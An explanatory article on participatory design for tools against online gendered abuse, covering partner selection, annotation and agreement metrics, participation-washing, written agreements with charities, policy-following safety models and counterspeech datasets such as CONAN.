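# Participatory design of tools against online harm: how partner organisations and affected communities shape datasets and annotation

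## What participatory design means for tools against online harm

Uli is a browser plugin from India that lets people hide abusive language in their social media feeds. Its makers wanted software that could recognise gendered abuse in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, so they worked with activists and researchers who had faced or responded to such abuse to define it. These activists and researchers then labelled more than 7,000 posts in each language, as Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues report in *The Uli Dataset* (2023).

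Participatory design means designing a system with the people who will use it or feel its effects, and sharing the decisions with them. Here the system is a mitigation tool, which is software meant to reduce a harm, such as a classifier that detects abuse, a filter like Uli, a monitoring dashboard, or a program that drafts replies to hate speech. A partner is an organisation or group, often a charity or a campaign group, that works with the researchers on the project and speaks from experience of the harm. The affected community is everyone the harm targets, including people no organisation represents, so a partner can know the community well without speaking for all of it.

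Most such tools depend on annotation, in which people read items of data and attach labels to them. In practice, whoever defines the labels decides what the tool treats as harm. For example, a reply might attack a woman journalist for her religion without mentioning her sex. It would not count as gendered abuse if the label required a reference to gender, but it would if the label covered any hate speech aimed at a woman, as the Uli annotators thought it should. Software trained under the broader definition would hide the reply from her, but the same software trained under the narrower one would not.

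### From trade unions to machine learning

Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s. In 1970, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to start its own research into the computer systems that employers were bringing in, and the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with it. Ehn, an insider in the movement, recalls in *Scandinavian Design* that the first plan failed. Researchers were to carry out the studies, with four local unions as reference groups, but the union members could not apply the findings to their daily work. The local unions then chose the problems themselves, and groups of workers met at least twice a week to study them with the researchers' help. The best-known result was a series of agreements on computer systems, including a national one in April 1975. The national agreement obliged managers to inform employees' representatives, in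 language a non-specialist could follow, before decisions took effect.

DEMOS, a Swedish successor that ran from 1975 to 1979, shows how far such an inquiry can move from its original question. At a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, management was introducing a system that split repairs into timed steps as small as removing a cotter pin. The union asked the DEMOS researchers only to check the timings. After discussion, the union and researchers agreed that deskilling was the larger danger, and the union went on to investigate production planning as a whole. Partners who come to check annotation labels may similarly object to the question annotators were asked.

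Participatory design has a mixed record. In the UTOPIA project (1981 to 1984), researchers and the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union designed software for newspaper page make-up, using paper mock-ups because formal system descriptions had proved too abstract. Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, report that the system was tested at several newspapers and eventually sold to another company. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, report that the vendor ran short of capital and the system never went into use. Their more basic criticism is that the project helped the skilled graphic workers the union represented at the expense of others in the same trade, including the women who typed up journalists' copy. The interests of a partner organisation can likewise differ from those of the wider community.

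Ehn supports participation because it makes work more democratic and because skilled users help to build better products. According to *Power to the People* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), large American companies in the 1970s and 1980s adopted it mainly to improve products. AI research largely missed these early waves of participation. It began to need outsiders in large numbers once its methods depended on data that people had produced or labelled. More than 49,000 crowd workers in 167 countries checked the pictures for ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million images used to train and compare vision systems. By July 2020 a leading machine-learning conference had a workshop on the subject, *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning*. Kulynych, Madras and colleagues organised it to focus on the gap in power between the designers of a system and the people it affects.

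In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) count the ImageNet workers' labelling as participation, a form of work that usually goes unacknowledged and that researchers should recognise and pay for. They also warn that participation can be cosmetic, which they call "participation-washing". Mushkani (2026) is stricter in *Voices in the Loop*, a survey of 131 projects, and counts a project as participatory only if it documents a way for affected people, their representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions. This stricter test seems more useful for judging a dataset. Under it, survivors of abuse who are paid to apply a finished set of labels are doing skilled work, which becomes participatory design when they can change the labels.

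### How much say participants have

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on nine traditions, from service design to participatory democracy, to distinguish four levels of influence: consult, include, collaborate and own. It describes each level along dimensions that include its goal, its scope (what is open to decision and who takes part) and the form that participation takes. The table condenses the grid as reproduced in *Participatory Design for Positive Impact* (Wilson, Howcroft and colleagues, 2025).

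| | Consult | Include | Collaborate | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | A better user experience | A system closer to people's preferences and values | Joint deliberation about features | Shaping what the system is for |
| **Scope: what is open** | The user interface | The data: finding, curating and labelling it | The overall design, including the task and the model's features | Whether to build the system, and why |
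| **Scope: who takes part** | People the team recruits for one-off feedback | People the team recruits for their expertise | People the community chooses | People the community chooses, with a central role throughout |
| **Form** | Questionnaires and interviews | Group discussions with the team | Continuing joint prototyping and decisions | Participants also decide how participation will work |

Dataset projects rarely fit in one column of the grid. Wilson and colleagues placed three of their own projects on it, and one of them gives an example of *consult*. To gather conversations for training a museum chatbot, the team asked pairs of Scottish Gaelic speakers to chat about exhibits, with one playing the guide and the other the visitor. The researchers designed the task, and the speakers gave their input by doing it and by commenting on it in emails. But the speakers also produced the underlying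 data, so the project counts as *include* in terms of what was open to decision.

The annotation work in Uli is a fuller example of *include*. The team recruited people for what they knew about abuse, and annotators discussed the posts they disagreed on.

The nearest example of *collaborate* is Equally Safe Online, a British project on online gender-based violence, meaning abuse that targets people for their gender. Three non-governmental organisations helped develop the proposal. In workshops and focus groups, participants described the violence they encounter and built categories for it, which became the basis of the label scheme. Wilson and colleagues still rate the project lower in some areas because the researchers chose whom to approach and had no specific plan for involving partners in designing the model, and because the funding timetable had fixed much of the topic and scope before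 real engagement began.

*Own* is the hardest level to illustrate with data about abuse. The closest cases come from Indigenous language technology, where, as Mushkani notes, a community may hold authority over the licensing and use of its language data. Such a community can refuse a use altogether. A partner can have ownership when the affected community does not, as in another of Wilson and colleagues' projects. Staff of a Scottish careers service defined what a careers chatbot should do, which counts as *own* for goal and for what was open to decision, but the young people who might use the chatbot had no such power.

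When Delgado and colleagues sorted 80 research papers by this grid, most were near the consulting end. Project leads chose the participants in 74 of them. Only 8 let participants influence the model itself, for instance its features or decision thresholds, and only 18 describe meeting the same participants more than once. No project let participants rule out AI as a solution. The search would probably have missed such a project, though, because it looked for papers that describe the design of an AI system.

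Still, *own* is not the right target for every project. Delgado and colleagues say that their levels describe types of participation and do not rank them, and one researcher they interviewed pointed out that participants "have a life to live". Support organisations are short of time too. Two years in, Equally Safe Online had no finished dataset, partly because pressures on its partners repeatedly delayed sessions. A small role, honestly described, may suit a partner better than a large one it does not have the staff to fill.

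### Principles for a community's data

The grid gives little guidance on how researchers should treat the people behind the data. *Guiding Principles for Participatory Design-inspired Natural Language Processing* (Caselli, Cibin and colleagues, 2021) proposes nine principles for language-processing projects, four of which directly concern data.

- **Data and communities are not separate things.** Language data comes from speakers, who should have a part in the different stages of building a system. Caselli and colleagues searched the main archive of computational linguistics for papers that mention "community" and inspected 100 of them. Nine showed some engagement with a community of speakers, and none gave the community an active part in designing the solution.
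- **Community involvement is not scraping.** A program can copy text from the web without anyone meeting its authors. Working with a community means explaining what the data is for, how the system will use it, and what the risks and benefits are. In a small group, all information is sensitive.
- **Never stop designing.** A dataset reflects a particular period, medium and population. Developers should therefore plan from the start for a community to adapt the tool, with a feedback channel that suits the people concerned.
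- **There is a thin line between consent and intrusion.** Jargon produces uninformed consent, while assuming that people know nothing about technology is a mistake in the other direction. Researchers must accept that a community may refuse.

Caselli and colleagues derived these recommendations from their own experience, mostly in Europe, and from two fictional scenarios, so they are not findings about what improves a dataset. The principle that ties data to its speakers is also harder to apply to abuse, because the people who wrote the posts are often the abusers and the affected community appears in the data as the target. Researchers then owe explanations and care to people who did not write the text.

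Refusal is also awkward in practice. Wilson and colleagues observe that funders want detailed plans long before researchers have engaged with a community, so it is easier for researchers to leave out engagement than to plan for the chance that the community might refuse.

### From labelled posts to a classifier

Annotation produces a table with a post and its label in each row. To turn this into a classifier, developers usually start from a language model that has learned general patterns from a large body of text. The model takes in a post and produces a score between 0 and 1 for "harmful". A training program compares that score with the human label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to move the score towards the label. It goes through all the training posts this way, usually several times (up to five for Uli). Developers then choose a threshold, such as 0.5, above which the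 tool flags a post. The written definition of harm affects this process only through the annotators' labels.

Developers can also skip the training, give the written definition to a large general-purpose model and ask it to judge posts. They still need labelled posts to find out how well it does.

A model can do well on the posts it trained on simply by fitting their quirks, so developers divide the data into a training set, which they use to adjust the model, and a test set, which they keep back to measure it. Many projects divide their data at random. Arora and colleagues instead trained on posts that a single annotator had labelled and tested on posts that several had labelled, taking the majority's answer as correct. For English, that meant 6,035 training posts and 1,603 test posts. This split is sensible because it generally puts more than one person's judgement behind each test label.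 But the test labels follow the same definitions as the training labels, so a high score shows that the tool reproduces the annotators' judgements but not whether the definitions were any good.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful. The tool flags 120 posts, and 80 of those really are harmful.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that are truly harmful: 80 / 120, or about 0.67.
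- **Recall** is the share of harmful posts that the tool flags: 80 / 100, or 0.80.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.73.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A tool with perfect precision that finds only a tenth of the harmful posts has an F1 of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give a misleadingly high 0.55. Plain accuracy, the share of all posts a tool classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. The tool in the example is right on 94% of posts, but a tool that never flags anything would be right on 90%.

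Papers on abuse detection, including *The Uli Dataset*, often report macro F1, which is the plain average of the F1 score for harmful posts and the F1 score for harmless ones. A tool that gives every post the same answer always scores below 0.5, so that figure is a useful baseline for reading results.

A higher threshold tends to raise precision and lower recall. No formula can determine where to set it, because that depends on whether a missed threat or a wrongly hidden post does more damage. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so it doesn't account for that difference.

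### Agreement between annotators

All of these measures take the test labels as correct. A separate check is whether different annotators give the same post the same label, and the simplest version counts how often they agree. The trouble is that two people who label nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention to the posts. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

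alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means what chance would give, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

In a hypothetical example, two annotators label ten posts. Both label 2 posts "harmful" and 6 "harmless", and they disagree on the other 2. Raw agreement is 80%, so observed disagreement is 0.20. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 20, without replacement, differ. Each post that both annotators call "harmful" contributes 2 "harmful" labels and each disputed post contributes 1, which makes 6 "harmful" and 14 "harmless" labels. The probability is therefore 2 × 6 × 14 / (20 × 19), or about 0.44, and alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.44, or about 0.55.

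Alpha can fall when harm is rarer, even if raw agreement stays at 80%. If the annotators agree on "harmless" for 8 posts and differ on the other 2, the pool holds only 2 "harmful" labels, expected disagreement drops to about 0.19, and alpha falls to about −0.06. The 80% figure doesn't show that the annotators never agreed on a harmful post. Ten posts are far too few for a real study; in the original example, alpha would have risen from 0.55 to 0.79 if both annotators had labelled just one of the disputed posts "harmful".

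In the Uli data, alpha ranges from 0.258 to 0.721, depending on the language and the question. Alpha doesn't show why annotators disagree. They may have worked carelessly or been given a vague definition, but they may also have read a post with equal care and differed about whether it is abuse.

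## Choosing partners and settling what they decide

Careful annotators differ partly because they have encountered different kinds of abuse. The kinds a dataset covers therefore depend partly on whom the researchers invite, and researchers tend to start with people they can easily reach. In 47 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, the leads chose participants based on assumptions about their backgrounds and on who was available or volunteered, and one interviewee advised "just talk to some of your friends".

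### Organisations or individuals

A charity can put researchers in touch with people who would not answer an advertisement about abuse, and its staff can look after them during a session. Wilson and colleagues advertised for Gaelic speakers for their museum project, but for Equally Safe Online they approached established organisations because the topic was specialist and sensitive. Specialist youth workers from Rape Crisis, a network of support centres, later helped with that project's sessions with teenagers.

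The drawback is that someone at the organisation becomes a gatekeeper who decides which colleagues and clients hear about the project. Even the careers service in Wilson and colleagues' chatbot project filled its panel with people whom internal gatekeepers recommended. A charity may sensibly put forward clients who seem steady enough to spend an afternoon discussing abuse, but people whose experience is recent or severe then have less influence on the label scheme. People who have never contacted the charity are likely to be left out altogether. Birhane and colleagues observe that invitations to participate typically miss the worst-off, including people who read with difficulty, have no time to look for such opportunities or lack the right networks.

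Researchers can choose individuals instead of organisations. Tattle, an Indian organisation that makes datasets about online harm, uses purposive sampling, which means choosing people for particular characteristics rather than at random. According to *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026), Tattle looked for people who knew the relevant languages and harms, and deliberately included people from marginalised castes, classes and genders. Contributors to a Tattle benchmark for testing the safety of AI systems objected to a category called "sex-related crimes" and argued that it should focus on sexual violence. Individuals can evidently challenge a project's scope themselves, but they have nobody to negotiate for them, and the researchers alone decide which characteristics to select for.

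### Managers, front-line staff and survivors

The head of an organisation can usually promise staff time and sign an agreement. Front-line staff are more likely to know what current abuse looks like, but they may not be able to commit the organisation. If both are invited, junior staff may not want to contradict their manager in a meeting. The careers project used a Delphi study, in which a panel works towards consensus through several rounds of anonymous questionnaires. Only 3 of its 23 panel members dropped out. The anonymity should make it easier for junior staff to disagree, but in a charity with four employees, people would probably recognise each other's answers.

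Researchers also have to decide whether to work with the people harmed or with those who support them. A support worker has often seen many cases and can tell a common pattern from an unusual one, and a session about abuse will probably distress her less than it would a survivor. But her knowledge comes mostly from people who asked for help. Delgado and colleagues use the term "stand-ins" for participants who speak for a group they do not belong to, such as teachers playing the part of children or actors playing patients. They doubt that stand-ins can speak reliably for others. The same doubt applies to people who share a group's demographic profile. Members of a community differ, so a single survivor cannot represent all the others.

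Some projects involve both. For focus groups on replying to hate speech, Equally Safe Online worked with a specialist in financial and online abuse from Scottish Women's Aid. It also met young activists at the Compass Centre, a small rural charity, who were survivors themselves, as Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*

### One group or several

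A second or third group can identify harms that the first missed. In 2025 Equally Safe Online told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, about a session with Amina, a Muslim women's resource centre. Participants discussed men who post a picture of a former partner without her head covering. Moderators often fail to recognise this as gender-based violence because their categories are too narrow. A label scheme written with only one partner could easily have the same gap.

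Each extra group also means more meetings and more disagreement. Wilson and colleagues mention some conflict between participants from different backgrounds, although it did not prevent broader agreements. Adding partners does not necessarily bring in a wider range of people. Equally Safe Online worked mainly with feminist and children's rights charities, so it was less likely to hear from women who avoid such organisations or have never needed one.

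Teams often give one colleague the job of dealing with all these people. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) calls such colleagues "participation brokers" and examines how they manage the balance of power between developers and participants. A broker can spare partners much of the jargon, but may also keep them away from the people who build the model. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that the project's design specialists talked to participants a lot, but said, "I hardly got to talk to them at all".

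### Equally Safe Online, from proposal to tool

Researchers set up Equally Safe Online in response to a report by Glitch, a charity that tackles online abuse. The project received £1 million of public money, according to Heriot-Watt University's *AI algorithm to help tackle 'epidemic' of gender-based online abuse* (2022). Glitch was one of three partner organisations at the proposal stage, along with End Violence Against Women, which lobbies government on behalf of many organisations, and EmilyTest, which educates students about gender-based violence. The team also included a researcher affiliated with both a university and a non-governmental organisation.

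These partners were involved earlier than most, but at first only the heads of the organisations took part. The proposal had fixed much of the scope early and named the tools in advance. Equally Safe Online lists software to detect abuse, software to write replies to it, and a chatbot to support victims.

Partners shaped the label scheme in Equally Safe Online, which held focus groups over a year and a half. More junior staff joined as the work went on. Ten more organisations took part, including the Revenge Porn Helpline and an advice line for men, and the scheme changed as new people contributed. By contrast, participants in an earlier project in the same field applied a scheme that researchers had taken entirely from previous technical work.

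The researchers kept responsibility for the models and preferred to use the charities' limited time on the scheme, since the models would depend on it. Overstretched charities often had to postpone sessions, so it was hard to keep working with the same people, and some meetings felt more like consultation than collaboration.

The project still had no finished dataset after two years, but it has published more since then. In a second phase, 24 people aged 13 to 20 from three local Rape Crisis groups and the youth organisation Young Scot took part in workshops, according to University of Edinburgh's *Equally Safe Online*. The researchers used the young people's descriptions of online abuse to check the adults' scheme. Equally Safe Online's *Young People vs. Gender-Based Violence* (2025) reports that the descriptions matched the scheme well. The young people had a clearer effect on what the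 project collected. After these discussions, the researchers included images, memes and emojis, which research on this kind of abuse often leaves out. They gathered more than 7,000 posts with the surrounding conversations.

The research project was due to end in November 2025, the month it launched the young people's report. It has also shared the label scheme, but none of these accounts announces a public release of the dataset. A nine-month follow-on project set out to build a browser tool for people who face abuse on the platform X. Users choose from actions that partners helped to design, such as blocking, reporting and getting help. Heriot-Watt University's *Support Buddy* gives spring 2026 as the planned launch date, with release through the partners' own networks. Partners gained some say over what the tool does, several years after the proposal had settled which kinds of tool to build.

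Wilson and colleagues consider their outcome more centred on partners' needs than the outcomes of earlier work. This seems fair as a description of where the categories came from, but it does not show that the labels capture abuse any better. The researchers were also judging their own project, a bias they acknowledge.

### How often projects go beyond consultation

Equally Safe Online still gave its partners more influence than most published projects do. The table shows what Delgado and colleagues found in their 80 papers. (Wilson and colleagues give the number of papers as 59, but the original paper has 80.)

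| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let participants inform the user interface | 80 |
| Sought a closer fit between the system and people's preferences or values | 52 |
| Sought participants' help in shaping the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Let participants influence the model | 8 |
| Found participants through relationships with a community | 6 |
| Involved community members from start to finish | 3 |

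These figures probably overstate how participatory the field is, because Delgado and colleagues selected papers that describe participatory methods. Dinkar and colleagues reviewed 74 papers on counterspeech (replies that challenge hateful content), whether or not the papers mentioned participation. They classed 6 as "consult" and another 4 as "consult" or possibly "include". The other 64 (86%) lacked even a recognisable consultation. In 26 of the 74, the people who annotated or evaluated the replies were the papers' authors or other academics.

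This is partly because researchers reuse old data. Nearly half of the 74 papers took hate speech or counterspeech from an existing dataset, and two thirds of those used a version of CONAN, a family of datasets that workers from non-governmental organisations helped to create. A researcher can therefore publish on data made through participation without speaking to a partner. The original contributors have no obvious way to object if the later project uses their work badly.

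A lack of contacts and money also affects the choice of partners. One team in Dinkar and colleagues' survey turned to paid crowd workers because it had no direct access to experts in such organisations. The 12 researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed blamed short deadlines, management targets and the pressure to publish quickly. One admitted that the team had started with people it could easily contact and had left out the groups it most wanted to benefit.

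### Participation-washing

Such figures might only show that participation is difficult. The charge of participation-washing is more serious, because it means that a project is called participatory while participants have little power over the result. Sloane and colleagues give examples from older fields. In international development, powerful agencies have claimed the participation of local communities whose consent they had manufactured. Some cities require a public workshop before they approve a building project, but the experts may ignore what people say there.

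Birhane and colleagues find a precedent in British colonial rule in the 1920s, when administrators governed through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the appearance of participation. They quote the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation "without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". A dataset about abuse can gain legitimacy in a similar way by carrying a charity's name. Readers may assume that people who understand the harm approve of the labels, even if the charity attended only two meetings and changed nothing.

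Even genuine participation can have bad results. Birhane and colleagues describe a volunteer network of more than 400 people who built translation resources for African languages and made many of the decisions collectively. Companies could still use the results to improve commercial products without supporting the network. People asked only to help improve a model's performance tend to receive small, fixed tasks and little information about the rest of the system, so they may never learn whether it helps or harms their community.

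The usual reply is that full ownership is the wrong target for many projects. Some practitioners go further and argue that any participation is better than none. One told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours of people's time. Delgado and colleagues reject this argument because token participation can strengthen existing hierarchies or replace something more serious. They ask projects to specify how much authority participants will have, given the time and money available. Wilson and colleagues likewise want projects to choose a form of participation that suits their aims and circumstances. Sloane and colleagues accept short-term consultation where it is the most feasible and desired option, provided that researchers design it for the context.

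There is also a democratic argument against ownership. Birhane and colleagues warn that participation organised by private bodies cannot replace democratic politics. If a charity had complete control of a filter that a platform applied to everyone, it would decide what counts as abuse for millions of people who had never chosen it. This worry is much weaker for a browser plugin that people install themselves.

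The reply seems right about ownership, but it does not excuse a project that exaggerates its partners' role. Equally Safe Online does fairly well by that standard, because its partners built the categories and its researchers published an account of what they had not opened to discussion. Its weakness is in the timing of partners' decisions. The team let groups decline to take part, but the published accounts describe no stage at which the partners together could have decided against detection software.

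### What to put in writing

A written agreement lets both sides check later what they promised each other. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) describe meaningful participation as a ladder with three rungs, each depending on the one below. People first need enough information to decide whether to take part, then a free choice to agree or refuse, and finally the power to shape the outcome. Consent forms and information sheets, which Equally Safe Online used alongside in-person explanations, deal with the first two. The third requires a list of decisions and who makes each one.

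The table shows one possible way to divide decisions in a project that builds an abuse classifier. Another project might reasonably divide them differently.

| Decision | Who makes it | Can partners veto it? |
|---|---|---|
| Label definitions | Partners, with advice from researchers | They decide |
| Sources of posts | Researchers and partners together | Yes |
| Type of model | Researchers | No |
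| Threshold for flagging a post | Researchers and partners together | Yes |
| Example posts in publications | Researchers | Yes |
| Use of a partner's name | That partner | It decides |

A "no" in the last column is also useful, because a charity can then see what it would be lending its name to but could not control. If there are several partners, the agreement also has to specify whether one of them can block a decision alone.

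Vetoes matter most when someone else wants the data. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. Birhane and colleagues report that the community then kept the recordings from companies because it believed any technology built with them should directly benefit Māori people. Partners in an abuse project will rarely hold the data themselves, so the agreement would need to give them a veto over sharing it.

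Birhane and colleagues also offer 17 questions for planning a project, several of which would fit in such a document. These include whether participants can question the tool's existence, reopen decisions from earlier phases, or have the data collected again. These rights are expensive. If partners change a definition after annotators have labelled 5,000 posts, someone may have to check every post again. The budget and timetable need to allow for this so that partners can reopen decisions in practice.

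Another of the 17 questions is whether people can withdraw without direct or indirect harm to themselves or their communities. For a charity, indirect harm might mean that its clients lose access to the tool. The agreement should allow a partner to leave at any time without giving a reason, and should say what happens to its name and work if it does. Researchers can delete a partner's labels from a dataset, but the labels still influence any model already trained on them until someone retrains it without them. Researchers should therefore tell partners before each training run, while a withdrawal can still take full effect.

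Wilson and colleagues warn that a long wait between a partner's agreement and the start of funded research can put participation at risk. Staff leave and priorities change, so it makes sense to check with partners again once the money arrives. The document should also cover what happens when a partner does not answer. If silence counts as approval after two weeks, a charity that has just postponed its second session because it is short of staff could easily miss its chance to use the veto.

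## Deciding with partners what the tool does and what data it needs

A list of vetoes is of little use until both sides know what kind of tool they are building, because the tool determines what data they will spend the next year producing. Equally Safe Online's funding proposal promised, among other tools, software that detects abuse and software that replies to it. The first learns from labelled posts, while the second learns from posts paired with good replies, which a set of 5,000 labelled posts doesn't include.

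| Tool | Data it needs | What partners can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Word filter | A lexicon, meaning a list of abusive words and phrases | Slurs, coded spellings and the harmless uses of each |
| Classifier | Harmful and harmless posts with labels | Definitions, labels and difficult cases |
| Counterspeech system | Abusive messages paired with replies | Replies they would really send, and advice on when to stay silent |
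| Safety benchmark | Prompts for testing a chatbot, with a standard for its answers | Requests an abuser might plausibly type, and judgements of the answers |
| Policy-following model | A written policy and a labelled test set | The rules, the exceptions and the test labels |

Of these, a word filter takes the least work to build, since a few support workers could list the slurs they see most often in an afternoon. But it matches words regardless of context. In 1996, people in the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for the internet service AOL because a profanity filter matched four letters in the town's name (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*). Somebody also has to keep the list up to date, because abusers invent new spellings to get past moderation software. Two of the charities in Dinkar and colleagues'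 focus groups called this "algospeak".

Some abuse contains no slurs, only ordinary words. Meedan, a non-profit that builds tools against online harm with civil-society groups, describes an example in *Can machine learning help stop gender-based violence online?* The post prints a woman's address and urges someone to go and hurt her. A classifier can learn to flag it if the training data includes similar posts, along with harmless ones such as a complaint that the same woman's last article was terrible.

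A safety benchmark is a set of prompts that testers send to a chatbot to find out whether it gives harmful answers. It doesn't filter anything. Tattle's contributors disputed the "sex-related crimes" category of one such benchmark.

### Writing a policy instead of labelling thousands of posts

A policy-following model is a language model that reads a written policy and a post, then judges whether the post breaks the policy. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025 with weights that anyone can download. Users supply their own categories, definitions and thresholds (OpenAI, *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025), and they can change a definition without retraining the model. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI reports that the approach works especially well when a harm is changing quickly or when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier. Many charities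 have too few examples. They may understand a kind of abuse very well but have only a few dozen saved posts.

Smaller and faster models followed in 2026. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that answers a yes-or-no question, written by the user, about a text or image. In October 2026 PolicyLM, with 1.7 billion parameters, joined a collection of open models run by the safety-tool non-profit ROOST. According to Ponak and colleagues, it scores several categories at once and is fast enough for live chat. Some policies now come ready-made, such as the set for protecting teenagers in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

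A written policy can work about as well as examples. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared the two on posts from the social network Bluesky. They gave large general-purpose models either the platform's policy, in varying detail, or earlier moderation decisions to generalise from. On 1,000 random posts, the best model reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the best selection of examples. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22 because it missed nearly nine in ten of the harmful posts. Using examples took about three times as much time and money as using the policy.

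The random sample contained only about 27 harmful posts, so one extra false alarm could account for the gap between 0.60 and 0.59. The study also put its examples in the model's instructions, and training a classifier on thousands of labels may give a different result. In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) found that gpt-oss-safeguard missed more gendered abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili than models they had trained on partner-labelled posts.

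When Majumdar and colleagues gave models a policy with only short descriptions of the labels, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Detailed rules about what each label covers and exempts roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. Partners' knowledge should inform rules like these. A general policy on nudity would not catch a photograph of a woman without her usual head covering, but a support worker at Amina could explain in two sentences when such a photograph is abuse.

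Partners should test a model on their own policy before committing to it, because even one marketed for safety may not be a good choice. In the same study, Llama Guard, which specialises in safety, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, while its general-purpose base model had 0.44. Supplying the full policy didn't close the gap. ROOST and the company Musubi scheduled a workshop in October 2026 at which participants could run a policy they work with through several models and see where the results differed.

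Partners may not need to write the first draft of a moderation policy. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, built a system that searches the web and drafts a policy from a human-written description of the subject. In several domains, its drafts were competitive with policy sections written by experts. This weakens the case for asking a busy charity to write ten pages from scratch. The charity still has a role, because a web search finds only published material, and much of what support workers know has never been written down.

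Civil-society groups have started to try these models, but the published examples are mostly tests rather than everyday use. ROOST's *Open Collaboration in Action* describes a hackathon for gpt-oss-safeguard whose 75 participants included non-profits. Teams compared versions of a policy and tried to trick the model into wrong answers. ROOST cautions that even high-performing models are "not perfect solutions for every context".

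The labelled test set that such a model still needs can be large. If 2.7% of posts are harmful, as in the Bluesky sample, a random test set would need about 7,400 posts to include 200 harmful ones. Majumdar and colleagues paid between $17 and $63 each time they ran a commercial model over all 4,000 posts in their benchmark. For a small charity, the hours people spend labelling will probably be a greater burden than the computing fees.

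### Counterspeech: what the organisations wanted and what researchers built

Researchers who wanted software to write counterspeech needed examples of good replies. They first got these from people who replied to hate as part of their work. For the original CONAN dataset in 2019, staff of non-governmental organisations wrote both the hateful messages and the replies, and non-experts paraphrased the replies.

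Staff had a smaller part in later versions. For Multi-Target CONAN (2021) and DIALOCONAN (2022), software drafted material and staff checked and corrected it. For MTKGCONAN (2021), researchers took hateful messages from an existing dataset, generated replies automatically and asked staff to assess them. For IntentCONAN (2023), academics wrote the new replies. Some of this was sensible, because correcting a draft is quicker than composing a reply and spares staff from inventing hate speech. But someone who edits a draft is less likely to say that the situation called for a completely different reply or none.

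Dinkar and colleagues reviewed counterspeech research and found that much of the field later reused these datasets without going back to the organisations. The reviewers worry that this will cap performance. Most of the datasets also predate the wide use of large language models, so commercial models may have been trained on them and may repeat memorised replies. Dinkar and colleagues call this speculative, but if true, it would make test scores on the old data hard to trust.

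Readers should also check what "expert" means in such papers, because some use the word for staff of non-governmental organisations and others for computer scientists or linguists.

To find out what practitioners would want instead, Dinkar and colleagues ran focus groups with five organisations that work on online gender-based violence: End Violence Against Women, Glitch, Amina, Scottish Women's Aid and the Compass Centre. Participants looked at real posts, mainly from X, and discussed how best to respond while the researchers took notes. Before suggesting a reply, participants asked for information that no counterspeech dataset in the review records. The table lists what they asked for and how Dinkar and colleagues suggest obtaining it.

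| Information to record | Why it matters for the reply | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Date, views and shares of the post | A reply to an old post can bring it new attention | Automatically |
| The abuser's number of followers | Sarcasm may suit someone with a large audience, and a kinder tone someone without one | Automatically |
| The surrounding conversation | It may reveal whether the abuser knows the target | Automatically, though the link is hard to establish |
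| The kind of gender-based violence | When a crowd attacks one person, many quick replies may help more than one careful one | Annotators with training |
| The people involved: abuser, target and bystanders | One reply may need to shut down the abuser, support the target and educate bystanders | Annotators with training |
| Illegal language and sources of help | Some posts may break the law, and the target may need support | Partner organisations |

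Amina and Scottish Women's Aid raised the question of whether the abuser knows the target. They described small communities in which a man spreads lies or private pictures to cut a woman off from the people around her. The kind of witty reply one might give a stranger would be useless there, and possibly dangerous. Yet about 43% of the studies in the review don't mention which group the hate speech targets, and most of the others don't use that information.

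So researchers had mostly collected the text of messages, while the organisations wanted to know about the situation around them. Even CONAN had this problem, although staff wrote its data. A hateful message written for a dataset has no posting date, audience or history with its target, and CONAN's pairs of texts left nowhere to record such details. The staff had a real part in filling the dataset, but partners have much less influence if they can decide only what to write in each entry and can't add new kinds of information.

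The organisations did not all want the same tool. Some have strict rules against engaging with perpetrators, so they would have no use for software that answers abusers, but they might use software that drafts supportive messages to targets. The young activists at the Compass Centre agreed that every automatic reply should be clearly marked as artificial. They also agreed that the software should not have a female persona, because abusers might dismiss what it said, but they disagreed about whether to make it male or neutral. End Violence Against Women was wary of a bot that reinforced stereotypes about feminists, and preferred a humorous one. These choices also affect what data the tool needs. For example, a reply that begins "as a mother" is unsuitable for training a system that openly presents itself as software.

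Dinkar and colleagues did not test whether replies that take account of this context work better. They also heard from only five organisations, all concerned with one kind of abuse. Recording followers and past behaviour would also have a drawback, because researchers would hold much more information about identifiable people. Even so, the requests are specific enough that a new project could put them to its own partners before collecting any pairs.

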